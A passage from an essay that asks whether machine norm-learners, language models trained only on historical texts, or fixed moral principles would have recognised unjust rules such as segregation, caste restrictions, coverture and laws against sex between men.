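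Anderson can call this progress without assuming that the abolitionists were right. If people change their minds because something has corrected a known bias in their thinking, the new belief is more trustworthy than the old one. A machine could look for such changes without first knowing which side was right.

Her argument applies well to norm learners because a record of sanctions has the bias she describes. Powerful people do most of the punishing, so the record mainly shows what they object to. Caroline Norton's pamphlets described losses that no court had recorded as punishments. The Richmond Planet explained why its readers sat at the back of the streetcars, and the volunteers at Mahad gave their names to show that they would go to prison for a drink of water. A learner given these sources could at least have stopped treating obedience as agreement.

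The AI could still have reached the wrong conclusion if it had judged the protests by the majority's reaction. In the 1964 American National Election Studies, 63% of Americans thought civil rights campaigners pushed too fast and 58% thought they were hurting their own cause, according to a political scientist's figures quoted by Washington Monthly. Kristof's *A history of white delusion* reports that 85% of white Americans told Gallup in 1962 that Black children had as good a chance as white children of getting a good education. By then, Black parents had been suing over segregated schools for decades.

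Anderson could reply that contention needs time because powerful people often treat a challenge as insolence before they consider it as an argument. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to use during a dispute. A machine watching in 1964 would have had to decide whether the 63% were resisting a correction or had noticed a real fault in the campaign.

### Thieves object too

People complain about just punishments as well as unjust ones, so if every complaint counted against a rule, the learner would end up doubting the rule against theft. A complaint should count against a rule only to the extent that people make it more often when the punished act is harmless than when it is wrong.

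In the earlier example of joint inference, a learner that trusted the police was 86% sure that an act was wrong after seeing one person punished for it. The table uses invented rates to show how that belief changes depending on what the punished person does next.

| What the punished person does | How often, if the act is wrong | How often, if it is harmless | Belief that the act is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
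| Says they did not do it, or deserve mercy | 60% | 90% | 81% |
| Campaigns for everyone's right to do it | 1% | 20% | 24% |
| Does not campaign | 99% | 80% | 89% |

A thief who claims to be innocent, or to have been desperate, does not dispute that stealing is wrong, and he would probably call the police if somebody robbed him. Rosa Parks and the people who drank at Mahad said openly what they had done and argued that anyone should be free to do it. A learner that could distinguish these two kinds of objection would learn much more than one that only counted complaints.

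But some people do campaign for a right to harm others. Slave owners petitioned Parliament against abolition, and the higher castes at Mahad spent ten years in court. In the 1970s, Britain's Paedophile Information Exchange campaigned to abolish the age of consent. Its members belonged to a despised minority, risked prosecution and argued from general principles, so their campaign resembled the one for homosexual law reform in form.

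Anderson's account gives a way to distinguish them, because contention lets everyone affected by a claim respond to it. Adults who had been abused as children could describe what it had done to them, and their testimony refuted the claim that children were unharmed. Nobody could give comparable testimony about two men who had sex by choice in private. But a learner could use this test only if it looked for the people the act was done to and gave weight to harm, instead of just counting signatures.

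### People who left no petitions

The most oppressed people often leave the fewest records. They may not be able to write, print or travel, and speaking up may be dangerous. Wolfenden's committee took evidence from many police officers, judges, doctors and clergymen, but from only three men who openly said they were homosexual. One of them, the journalist Peter Wildeblood, had already been to prison for homosexual offences, but for anyone else, testifying meant admitting to a crime.

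A careless learner would treat this silence as evidence for the rule. At the rates in the table, each punished person who doesn't campaign multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by about 1.24, so twenty of them multiply the odds by 71. Its mistake is to assume that 20% of people punished for a harmless act would feel able to campaign. If fear lowers that figure to 1%, the same as for people punished for a real wrong, silence isn't evidence either way. The learner would therefore have to estimate how dangerous it was to object before drawing any conclusion from the silence.

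Historians have used other records where testimony is missing. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, mention researchers who have reconstructed enslaved people's lives from colonial ledgers. Slave owners also advertised in newspapers for people who had run away, and so unintentionally recorded acts of refusal. A norm learner could use such advertisements as evidence of dissent, but a simple one would count them as sanctions, and so as proof that a rule against running away was in force.

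More data would not fully solve the problem, because the archives are skewed too. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces a test of how well language models represent the past, describes the written record as a biased sample of past behaviour. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth report a similar warning from another researcher, that old inequalities of power partly determine which documents survive and which ones libraries digitise.

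### People who accept their place

Some people in an unjust position do not object to it, even in private. Ambedkar wrote that he took untouchability for granted as a small child, and Kuran's account of caste explains how whole communities could come to do the same. In Britain in 1889, more than a hundred women signed a published appeal against giving women the vote in parliamentary elections. A learner that checked only whether the people under a rule accepted it could have found some who did for almost any rule in these four histories.

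People also sincerely accept rules that are good for them, so it would be wrong to discount all such testimony. It is more useful to ask whether they still accept a rule after experiencing an alternative. Ambedkar stopped accepting the rule in childhood, and years abroad made it even harder for him to accept. After slavery ended in Jamaica, many freed people left the plantations for their own small farms when they could get land, although planters had long claimed that enslaved people were content. Anderson, borrowing a phrase from Mill, calls such episodes "experiments in living."

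People who have lived under both arrangements are not a random sample. Those who leave may have been the least contented, and some may later miss the security they had. But their testimony is better evidence than that of people who have never had a choice. It would often have come too late for the learner. In Mahad in 1926, for example, no untouchable could remember a time when the tank was open to them.

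### Language models trained on old texts

Researchers have recently trained language models only on texts from before a certain date, which gives limited evidence of what a machine might have learned from a society's books and newspapers. Language models are not strictly norm learners, however. Their training texts can contain dissent, but also the opinions of everyone else who got into print.

The largest model with documented answers on these subjects is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* reports that talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. When Polay and colleagues asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it said no and added that "Black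 and white should be kept separate." They also quote an answer that women are intellectually inferior to men.

These are individual answers, and the same model might answer differently another time. The developers used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge answers during later training, so talkie is not purely a product of its period. Polay and colleagues attribute its prejudice to its training texts, which were probably written mostly by white, male and elite writers. They can't check this because the developers have not released the list of sources.

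TypewriterLM, the model described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), has a published breakdown of its sources. Of its 54 billion tokens, nearly 98% come from Harvard Library's books, 0.07% from court proceedings at the Old Bailey in London, and about 1.5 in every million from a set of five pamphlets from the American Revolution. Luo and colleagues report no measurements of the model's answers on race, sex or religion. The one relevant answer they document is a mistake. An early version stated that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had ended segregation, because its data included a modern volume of congressional records misdated to 1789, the year the series began. They add that modern social values could also leak in and would be harder to detect.

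The Wieszcz models, trained on Polish texts from 1800 to 1918, come closest to a measurement of prejudice. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) had the largest of them continue 2,577 openings that named no group, and 320 continuations (12.4%) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these by hand and judged three to be prejudiced, which is too few for a reliable rate. Five modern language models scored an earlier selection, and their estimates of how much of it was prejudiced differed by a factor of more than six. When Kocur supplied a heading about "the Jewish question", a smaller model produced a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The measurements do not cover prejudice based on sex.

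Other projects give descriptions without figures. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Göttlich and colleagues write that their Ranke-4B models reproduce the moral judgments of their period more reliably than modern models do, but their account includes no measured answers on race, sex or religion.

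The most detailed figures come from modern models with some extra training on old novels. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 bestselling novels published from 1950 to 2019 and trained a separate version of each model on each decade's books. They then had every version complete the beginnings of sentences, 50 times each. The table shows some results for the model Llama 3.

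| Share of completions in which | 1950s novels | 1980s novels | 2010s novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| a chief executive is a woman | 8% | 4% | 22% |
| a woman is engaged to a woman | 2% | 0% | 12% |
| a mathematician is Black | 28% | 22% | 6% |
| a person who defaces a monument is Muslim | 22% | 36% | 48% |

The first two rows change roughly as one might expect from the history, but the third does not. The version trained on 1950s novels made the mathematician Black more often than white (28% against 20%), which is unlikely to be how readers of 1950s bestsellers pictured mathematicians. With 50 completions per prompt, the 8-point gap is only four answers. The original model had also been trained on a great deal of modern text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that people could still distinguish the output of such retrained models from real period writing, and they tentatively recommend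 training on old texts from the start.

Nobody appears to have measured what models trained only on period texts produce about sex between men, caste or the rights of wives. The little evidence available suggests that access to a society's writing would not have been enough to change the AI's conclusion. English-language print before 1931 included W. E. B. Du Bois's *The Souls of Black Folk* and decades of Black newspapers. Whatever share of this writing was in talkie's training data did not prevent its answer about the professor.

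One reason may be that a model trained to predict text learns most from what its sources repeat most often. By Anderson's argument, a pamphlet would carry weight because of who wrote it and whom it answered, even if few copies survived. To make a model weigh texts this way, a designer would have had to decide beforehand that Caroline Norton's account of losing her sons should count for more than another edition of Blackstone.

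## Would principles fixed in advance have done better?

A designer could also give the learner a moral principle at the start and have it reject any rule that conflicts with the principle, however often people enforce the rule. The principle would have to come from outside the record of punishments, because the learner would use it to judge that record. A few people judged the rules in these histories this way while the authorities were still enforcing them.

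### Bentham looks for a reason to punish

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, judged acts and laws by their effects on happiness. About 1785, when English courts could hang men for sodomy, he applied this principle to the law in *Offences Against One's Self*, an essay that stayed unpublished for almost two centuries (Bentham, 1978). He wrote that he had tormented himself for years looking for a reason to treat sex between men so severely, and could find none.

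He started from the premise that the law should punish an act only if the act does harm and the punishment does less. He argued that the act causes no pain to the people who take part, because both are willing. If one is unwilling, it is a different offence, "a kind of rape". The act also gives no one else a reason to be afraid, since it involves only those who choose it. At worst its example leads others to do the same, which is no danger if the act is harmless.

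Bentham then tested the harms that other writers had alleged.

| Alleged harm | Bentham's answer |
|---|---|
| It weakens men (Montesquieu) | It was common among Greek and Roman soldiers, who had a reputation for being stronger and braver than any modern nation. |
| It would end the human race if it became general (Voltaire) | Food limits population more than desire does, and men need less than a hundredth of their sexual capacity to keep up the numbers. If population were the reason for punishing, monks would deserve worse. |
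| It deprives women of husbands | Men also marry for children, family alliances and lifelong company, and the ancient writers who desired boys desired women too. |

Bentham had found no harm that could explain the punishment, so he looked for another reason. Legislators who cared about harm would have punished the most obvious harms first. But when England made sodomy a capital crime, a man who maimed another faced only prison and a fine, and someone who maliciously destroyed property only had to pay for it. Bentham concluded that the real reason was the antipathy that people with the power to punish felt for the offenders. This is a form of joint inference that uses the order in which laws appeared instead of a series of arrests.

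### When disgust counts as harm

Disgust is also a kind of pain, which was a problem for Bentham's principle. He admitted that the pain people felt at the thought of sex between men was a reason to punish it, and that the pleasure they would take in the punishment was another. Suppose 1,000 men each gain 1,000 units of happiness from sex with other men, while five million people each lose one unit by thinking about it. A machine that only added up these numbers would calculate that the sex does five times as much harm as good.

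Bentham replied that the disgust rested on prejudice, so good arguments could reduce it, and that it was already a heavy punishment for these men without any help from the courts. If dislike were a sufficient reason to punish, a government could punish any heresy it chose. A Protestant who wanted to burn men for sodomy on this ground could not consistently condemn the Portuguese for burning Jews. Prosecutions also caused harm, because two men who had been alone together could not disprove an accusation, and robbers extorted money by threatening to make one.

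The comparison with heresy is convincing, but it is not a calculation. A machine would reach Bentham's conclusion reliably only if its designer told it to ignore pain that comes from prejudice, which amounts to adding another principle.

A good principle can also lead to a bad conclusion if the facts are wrong. Physicians in Bentham's time all agreed that masturbation ruined people's health, so he believed it did far more damage than sex between men. He opposed punishing it only because offenders could easily avoid discovery. An AI with the same principle and the same medical books would have made the same mistake.

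The argument also depends on who can consent. Many of Bentham's ancient examples involve boys, but he treats willingness as enough and leaves the sexual conduct of minors to "domestic discipline". Without a separate rule about age, a machine that followed his premises literally could have excused the abuse of children along with sex between men.

### Condorcet and Mill put the burden on the rule's defenders

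In July 1790, a year into the French Revolution, the mathematician and politician Nicolas de Condorcet argued in *On Admitting Women to the Rights of Citizenship* that women should have the vote. He started from the premise that people have rights because they can feel, form moral ideas and reason about them. Women can do all of this, so either they have the same rights as men or nobody has any. He challenged his opponents to name a natural difference between the sexes that could justify excluding women. He replied to those who mentioned pregnancy that nobody had thought of taking rights away from men who had gout every winter.

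Condorcet applied the same principle to Protestants, Jews and enslaved people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Feminism* calls his support for women's rights exceptional even for an enlightened thinker. His proposal met wide opposition.

John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869) attacked coverture as well as the denial of the vote. Mill thought that anyone who wants to restrict a person's freedom, or to treat people unequally, has to justify it. He argued that long acceptance did not justify women's subordination, because no society had compared it with equality and chosen it. He thought it had begun only because men were stronger, and that the law had turned that strength into a right.

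Mill also had an answer for a learner that mistook the effects of coverture for a lack of ability. He argued that nobody could know what women were naturally capable of while law and upbringing limited what they did. If women could not do a job, he reasoned, competition would keep them out of it without a law. When he married Harriet Taylor in 1851, he wrote a formal protest against the powers the law gave him over her. He had no legal way to give them up, so he promised never to use them.

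A designer could build this burden of proof into a machine, so that it treated every status rule as unjust until someone showed a relevant difference between the groups. This would work better than the tests of a rule's form, which could not easily distinguish segregation from a ban on children driving. Accident figures could justify the driving ban, but the higher castes at Mahad had no comparable evidence. The machine would still have to judge the evidence it was given, and defenders of unjust rules often offered some. In 1873, for example, Edward Clarke, a former professor at Harvard's medical school, claimed that too much study could damage young women's reproductive health.

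### All men are created equal

Many people have held a principle as good as Condorcet's without applying it to the people they oppressed. The American Declaration of Independence of 1776 states that all men are created equal. Most of its 56 signers owned slaves, and Thomas Jefferson, who drafted it, owned more than 600 people over his lifetime. The Online Library of Liberty's *The Best of the OLL No. 50* notes that the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789 did not mention women. The playwright Olympe de Gouges responded in 1791 with a declaration of the rights of woman.

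In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, but he too made an exception, for what he called backward societies, where he thought despotism was legitimate if it aimed at improvement. He had worked for 35 years at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. A machine that followed his principle with this exception would have opposed a husband's power over his wife in London but accepted British rule over a woman in Bombay.

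A norm learner would be especially likely to get these exceptions wrong if it used people's behaviour to infer whom a principle covered. Roger Taney, the chief justice of the United States, used this method in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* in 1857. He conceded that the words of the Declaration of Independence seemed to cover the whole human family. But he reasoned that if the signers had meant to include Black people, their conduct would have flatly contradicted their principles. He concluded that they had not meant to, without seriously considering that they might have been hypocrites, and used this conclusion to support his ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens.

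A designer would therefore have to specify both the principle and the people it covers, and someone would have to choose the designer. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because people can be mistaken. But Gabriel also asks who has the right to decide which principles to put into a machine when people disagree about morality. He thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles that people with different beliefs can accept, rather than to identify the one true moral theory.

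That would be a better procedure than leaving the choice to an engineer, but someone would again have to decide whom to include. All the delegates to Alabama's 1901 constitutional convention were white, and one of their main aims was to stop Black citizens from voting. If the same delegates had met to choose a machine's principles, they would have thought their procedure fair.

### Dworkin's sifting

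Bentham wanted to discount disgust that came from prejudice, but he gave no general way of recognising it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed one in *Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals* (1966), his contribution to the debate between Devlin and Hart. Dworkin accepted that a community's morality might matter to its laws, but he objected that Devlin had counted every strong feeling as part of that morality.

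Dworkin argued that a person who condemns an act has taken a moral position only if they can give a suitable reason, and he ruled out four kinds of reason.

- Prejudice, such as the claim that homosexual men are inferior because they are not real men.
- Personal aversion, such as "they make me sick". Someone may be disgusted because an act is wrong, but the disgust doesn't make it wrong.
- Rationalisation, which means relying on a factual claim so implausible that the speaker would not accept such weak evidence on other subjects.
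- Borrowed opinion, such as "everyone knows it's a sin".

Dworkin also expected people to be consistent. Someone who condemns homosexuality because the Bible forbids it should take the Bible's other commands equally seriously. A person could claim that an act is self-evidently wrong, but that claim might also conflict with their other beliefs. He thought a legislator should examine a supposed moral consensus in this way before acting on it.

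A language model could do some of this sorting by labeling statements as disgust or hearsay and checking factual claims, such as the Somerset judge's assertion that homosexuality spread like a pestilence. But it would need people's reasons, which an arrest record doesn't contain. People can also give an acceptable reason in place of their real one. Wolfenden's witnesses, for example, had a motive to talk about protecting boys instead of admitting that homosexual men repelled them.

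The sifting could also remove the wrong people's views. An educated segregationist with a consistent theory of racial hierarchy might pass, while a neighbour sickened by a lynching but unable to explain why would fail. Dworkin also identified prejudice partly by a society's own conventions about which characteristics are irrelevant to a person's merit. Race was irrelevant by the conventions of his readers in 1966, but not by those of most white Alabamians in 1900. A designer in Alabama then would have had to list race as irrelevant, as with the swap test.

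### Children who reject unjust laws

Developmental psychologists distinguish moral rules from conventional ones by asking whether a rule depends on someone's say-so. In research associated with Elliot Turiel, young children said that hitting another child would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that they could wear pyjamas to school if the school permitted it. They objected to hitting because it hurt the other child, and to pyjamas because there was a rule about dress.

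A learner with this distinction could have recorded the Richmond seating rules without concluding that sitting in the wrong seat was immoral, since only the company's rules made it an offence. In *The Relation between Law and Morality* (2001), Charles Helwig and Urszula Jasiobedzka studied how children apply similar reasoning to laws. They presented children aged about 6 to 11 with imaginary laws, some with a useful purpose, such as traffic safety or vaccination, and others that discriminated, for example by denying a group of people schooling or medical care. Even the youngest children considered whether a law was just, and children at every age thought it less wrong to break an unjust law than a beneficial one.

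These children could judge a law without relying on whether anyone enforced it, which the norm learner could not do. But they were judging laws in an invented country, and they lived in a modern society that teaches children to object to discrimination. The study doesn't show that a white child in Montgomery in 1955 would have judged the bus ordinance the same way.

People also disagree about which rules are moral. In 1987 the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues reported interviews with residents of Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India. Many of them thought it gravely wrong for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father died, and did not think a change of custom would make it acceptable. Turiel and others replied that these people believed such acts would harm the father's soul, so they shared other people's moral concern about harm but disagreed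 about the facts. If that is right, a machine might resolve some disputes about caste pollution with factual evidence, though evidence about souls would be harder to get.

### Training a machine on reversed lessons

In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Taylor Olson (2022) proposed turning this distinction into a test for machines. He starts by observing that a system that takes all its values from data will have good values only if the data happens to be good. One of his examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was repeating their abuse within a day.

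In the proposed test, the machine first learns from a normal set of examples, with labels such as "you should not hit others with a bat". It then learns from a second set that reverses the labels and adds false exceptions, such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop. The tester asks the same questions before and after. The machine should change its answers about conventions, because those depend on what people currently accept, but not its answers about moral rules. It should also be able to trace each moral answer back to a basic principle, and to answer "uncertain" when it can't determine the answer.

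None of the norm learners described so far could observe the introduction of segregation without coming to accept it as a norm. Under Cranefield and colleagues' formula, enough new punishments can establish any rule that the learner can represent.

However, the test depends on its designer correctly labelling rules as moral or conventional. A designer in Alabama in 1900 might have put "Black and white people should not marry" among the moral rules. The machine would then have passed by ignoring what the civil rights movement later tried to teach it. Olson's own example of a conventional offence is a boy entering a girls' bathroom, which some people would class as a moral offence. Olson acknowledges a related objection, that encoding principles in a machine just gives the people who encode them a higher status than everyone else. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on one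 society's outlook, but says he takes the objection seriously.

### Observed facts and fixed principles

Several researchers have proposed hybrids, in which a machine learns facts from observation but takes its principles from elsewhere. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) made an early argument for this in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*. They criticised inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from what they do, because a machine that watches injustice may learn to reproduce it.

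Arnold and colleagues give the example of a simulated shopper who wants a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to him. If he buys it, he gains 30. If he steals it, he gains 60 but loses 100 if the shop catches him. He therefore gains more on average by stealing whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%, and a machine that learns from such shoppers will learn to shoplift. They concluded that a machine should contain explicit legal and moral principles that people can inspect and correct.

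Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson proposed a more detailed hybrid in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021). They express ethical principles in formal logic and derive statements about the world that must be true for an action to be ethical. The machine then checks those statements by observation. Suppose an ambulance driver wants to use the siren to get home faster. One principle requires that the driver's reasons would still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. Whether other motorists would still give way to sirens in that case is a factual question, which a machine can investigate. Bentham's essay likewise combines a fixed principle with evidence from history.

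Another of their principles, respect for autonomy, forbids interfering with what other people may ethically choose to do. A machine on a Montgomery bus could have observed that the driver was making passengers move against their will. But to apply the principle, it would have had to count the passengers' choices as equal to the driver's. A designer could easily have left somebody out. For example, a designer who accepted the doctrine that husband and wife were one person in law could have concluded that a wife had no separate will for her husband to interfere with.

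Olson and Kenneth Forbus built a small hybrid of fixed principles and learning in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (2023). They gave a norm learner some basic moral prohibitions and rules for reasoning from them, then exposed it to misleading testimony. The learner could still judge moral situations correctly and continue to learn conventions. This shows that fixed principles can keep a learner's moral judgments correct despite bad data, at least when the right answers are clear to everyone involved.

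### Human rights as a limit on the law

Designers could use principles that governments have already agreed to instead of writing their own. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems should generally follow the law, as a minimum standard to which designers can add others. They consider it clear that a well-designed system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about laws that are not openly immoral but reinforce existing inequalities, such as a tax that mainly hurts a minority with little political power.

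Kolt and colleagues worry that letting a machine choose which laws to follow could make the law less clear, cause it to be applied unequally and gradually weaken the rule of law. One response they suggest is to align machines with the universal human rights in international law, even where a country's own laws violate those rights. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when it drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for the original "constitution" of its Claude models, the list of principles used to train them. According to Kolt and colleagues, the revised constitution does not incorporate the declaration in this way.

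The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, so a machine in Montgomery in 1955 could have used it. The declaration rules out discrimination by race, sex or birth and gives husbands and wives equal rights in marriage, which covers segregation, caste and coverture. Hansa Mehta, the Indian delegate, had "all men" changed to "all human beings" in the first article because she feared governments would read the original wording as excluding women.

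The declaration does not mention sexual orientation. It protects privacy, as does the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, but in the 1950s the European Commission of Human Rights rejected complaints from men convicted under Germany's Paragraph 175. It held that a state could punish homosexuality to protect health or morals. In 1981 the European Court of Human Rights decided that Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men violated the right to private life, though the wording of that right had not changed. A machine that relied on official interpretations would have accepted such laws in 1957 and rejected them in 1981. One that interpreted the text for itself would have had the discretion that worries Kolt and colleagues.

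Rights can also conflict. The higher castes at Mahad claimed the tank as their property, and the declaration protects property too. A machine would have had to decide that access to water mattered more, or check the land records, as Vaidya did. The declaration did not yet exist in the three earlier decades of the twentieth century when many of these rules were strictest, so the machine's designers would have had to choose between older documents, such as those of 1776 and 1789.

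### Learning which way morality is moving

Fixed principles may contain the mistakes of their time, so some researchers want machines to learn how moral views change. In 2024, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released *ProgressGym*, which contains texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and 18 language models further trained on texts from particular centuries. Researchers can use these models as stand-ins for people of each period and test whether an AI system keeps up with people's changing values, predicts the next change, or influences the values it is learning from.

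One of the methods Qiu and colleagues tested predicts that if people's preferences changed between two periods, they will keep changing in the same direction. The polls of white Southerners on mixed seating give a rough idea of how this might have worked. A straight line from about 4% acceptance in 1942 to about a quarter in 1956 predicts 36% in 1963 and a majority by about 1973. The actual figure in 1963 was around half, so the method would have predicted the right direction but underestimated the speed.

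But a trend in opinion is not necessarily progress. A machine extrapolating from English police records between 1931 and 1955 would have predicted ever more prosecutions for homosexuality. Germany's law grew harsher in 1935, after more than sixty years in force. To tell an improvement from a decline, the machine would need a standard other than the trend, such as one of the principles above or Anderson's test of whether a change corrects a known bias.

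A learner in Richmond in 1904 could have compared the new streetcar rules with the previous forty years, when Black and white passengers had sat together. It would have predicted stricter segregation, and that prediction would have been correct for the next few decades.
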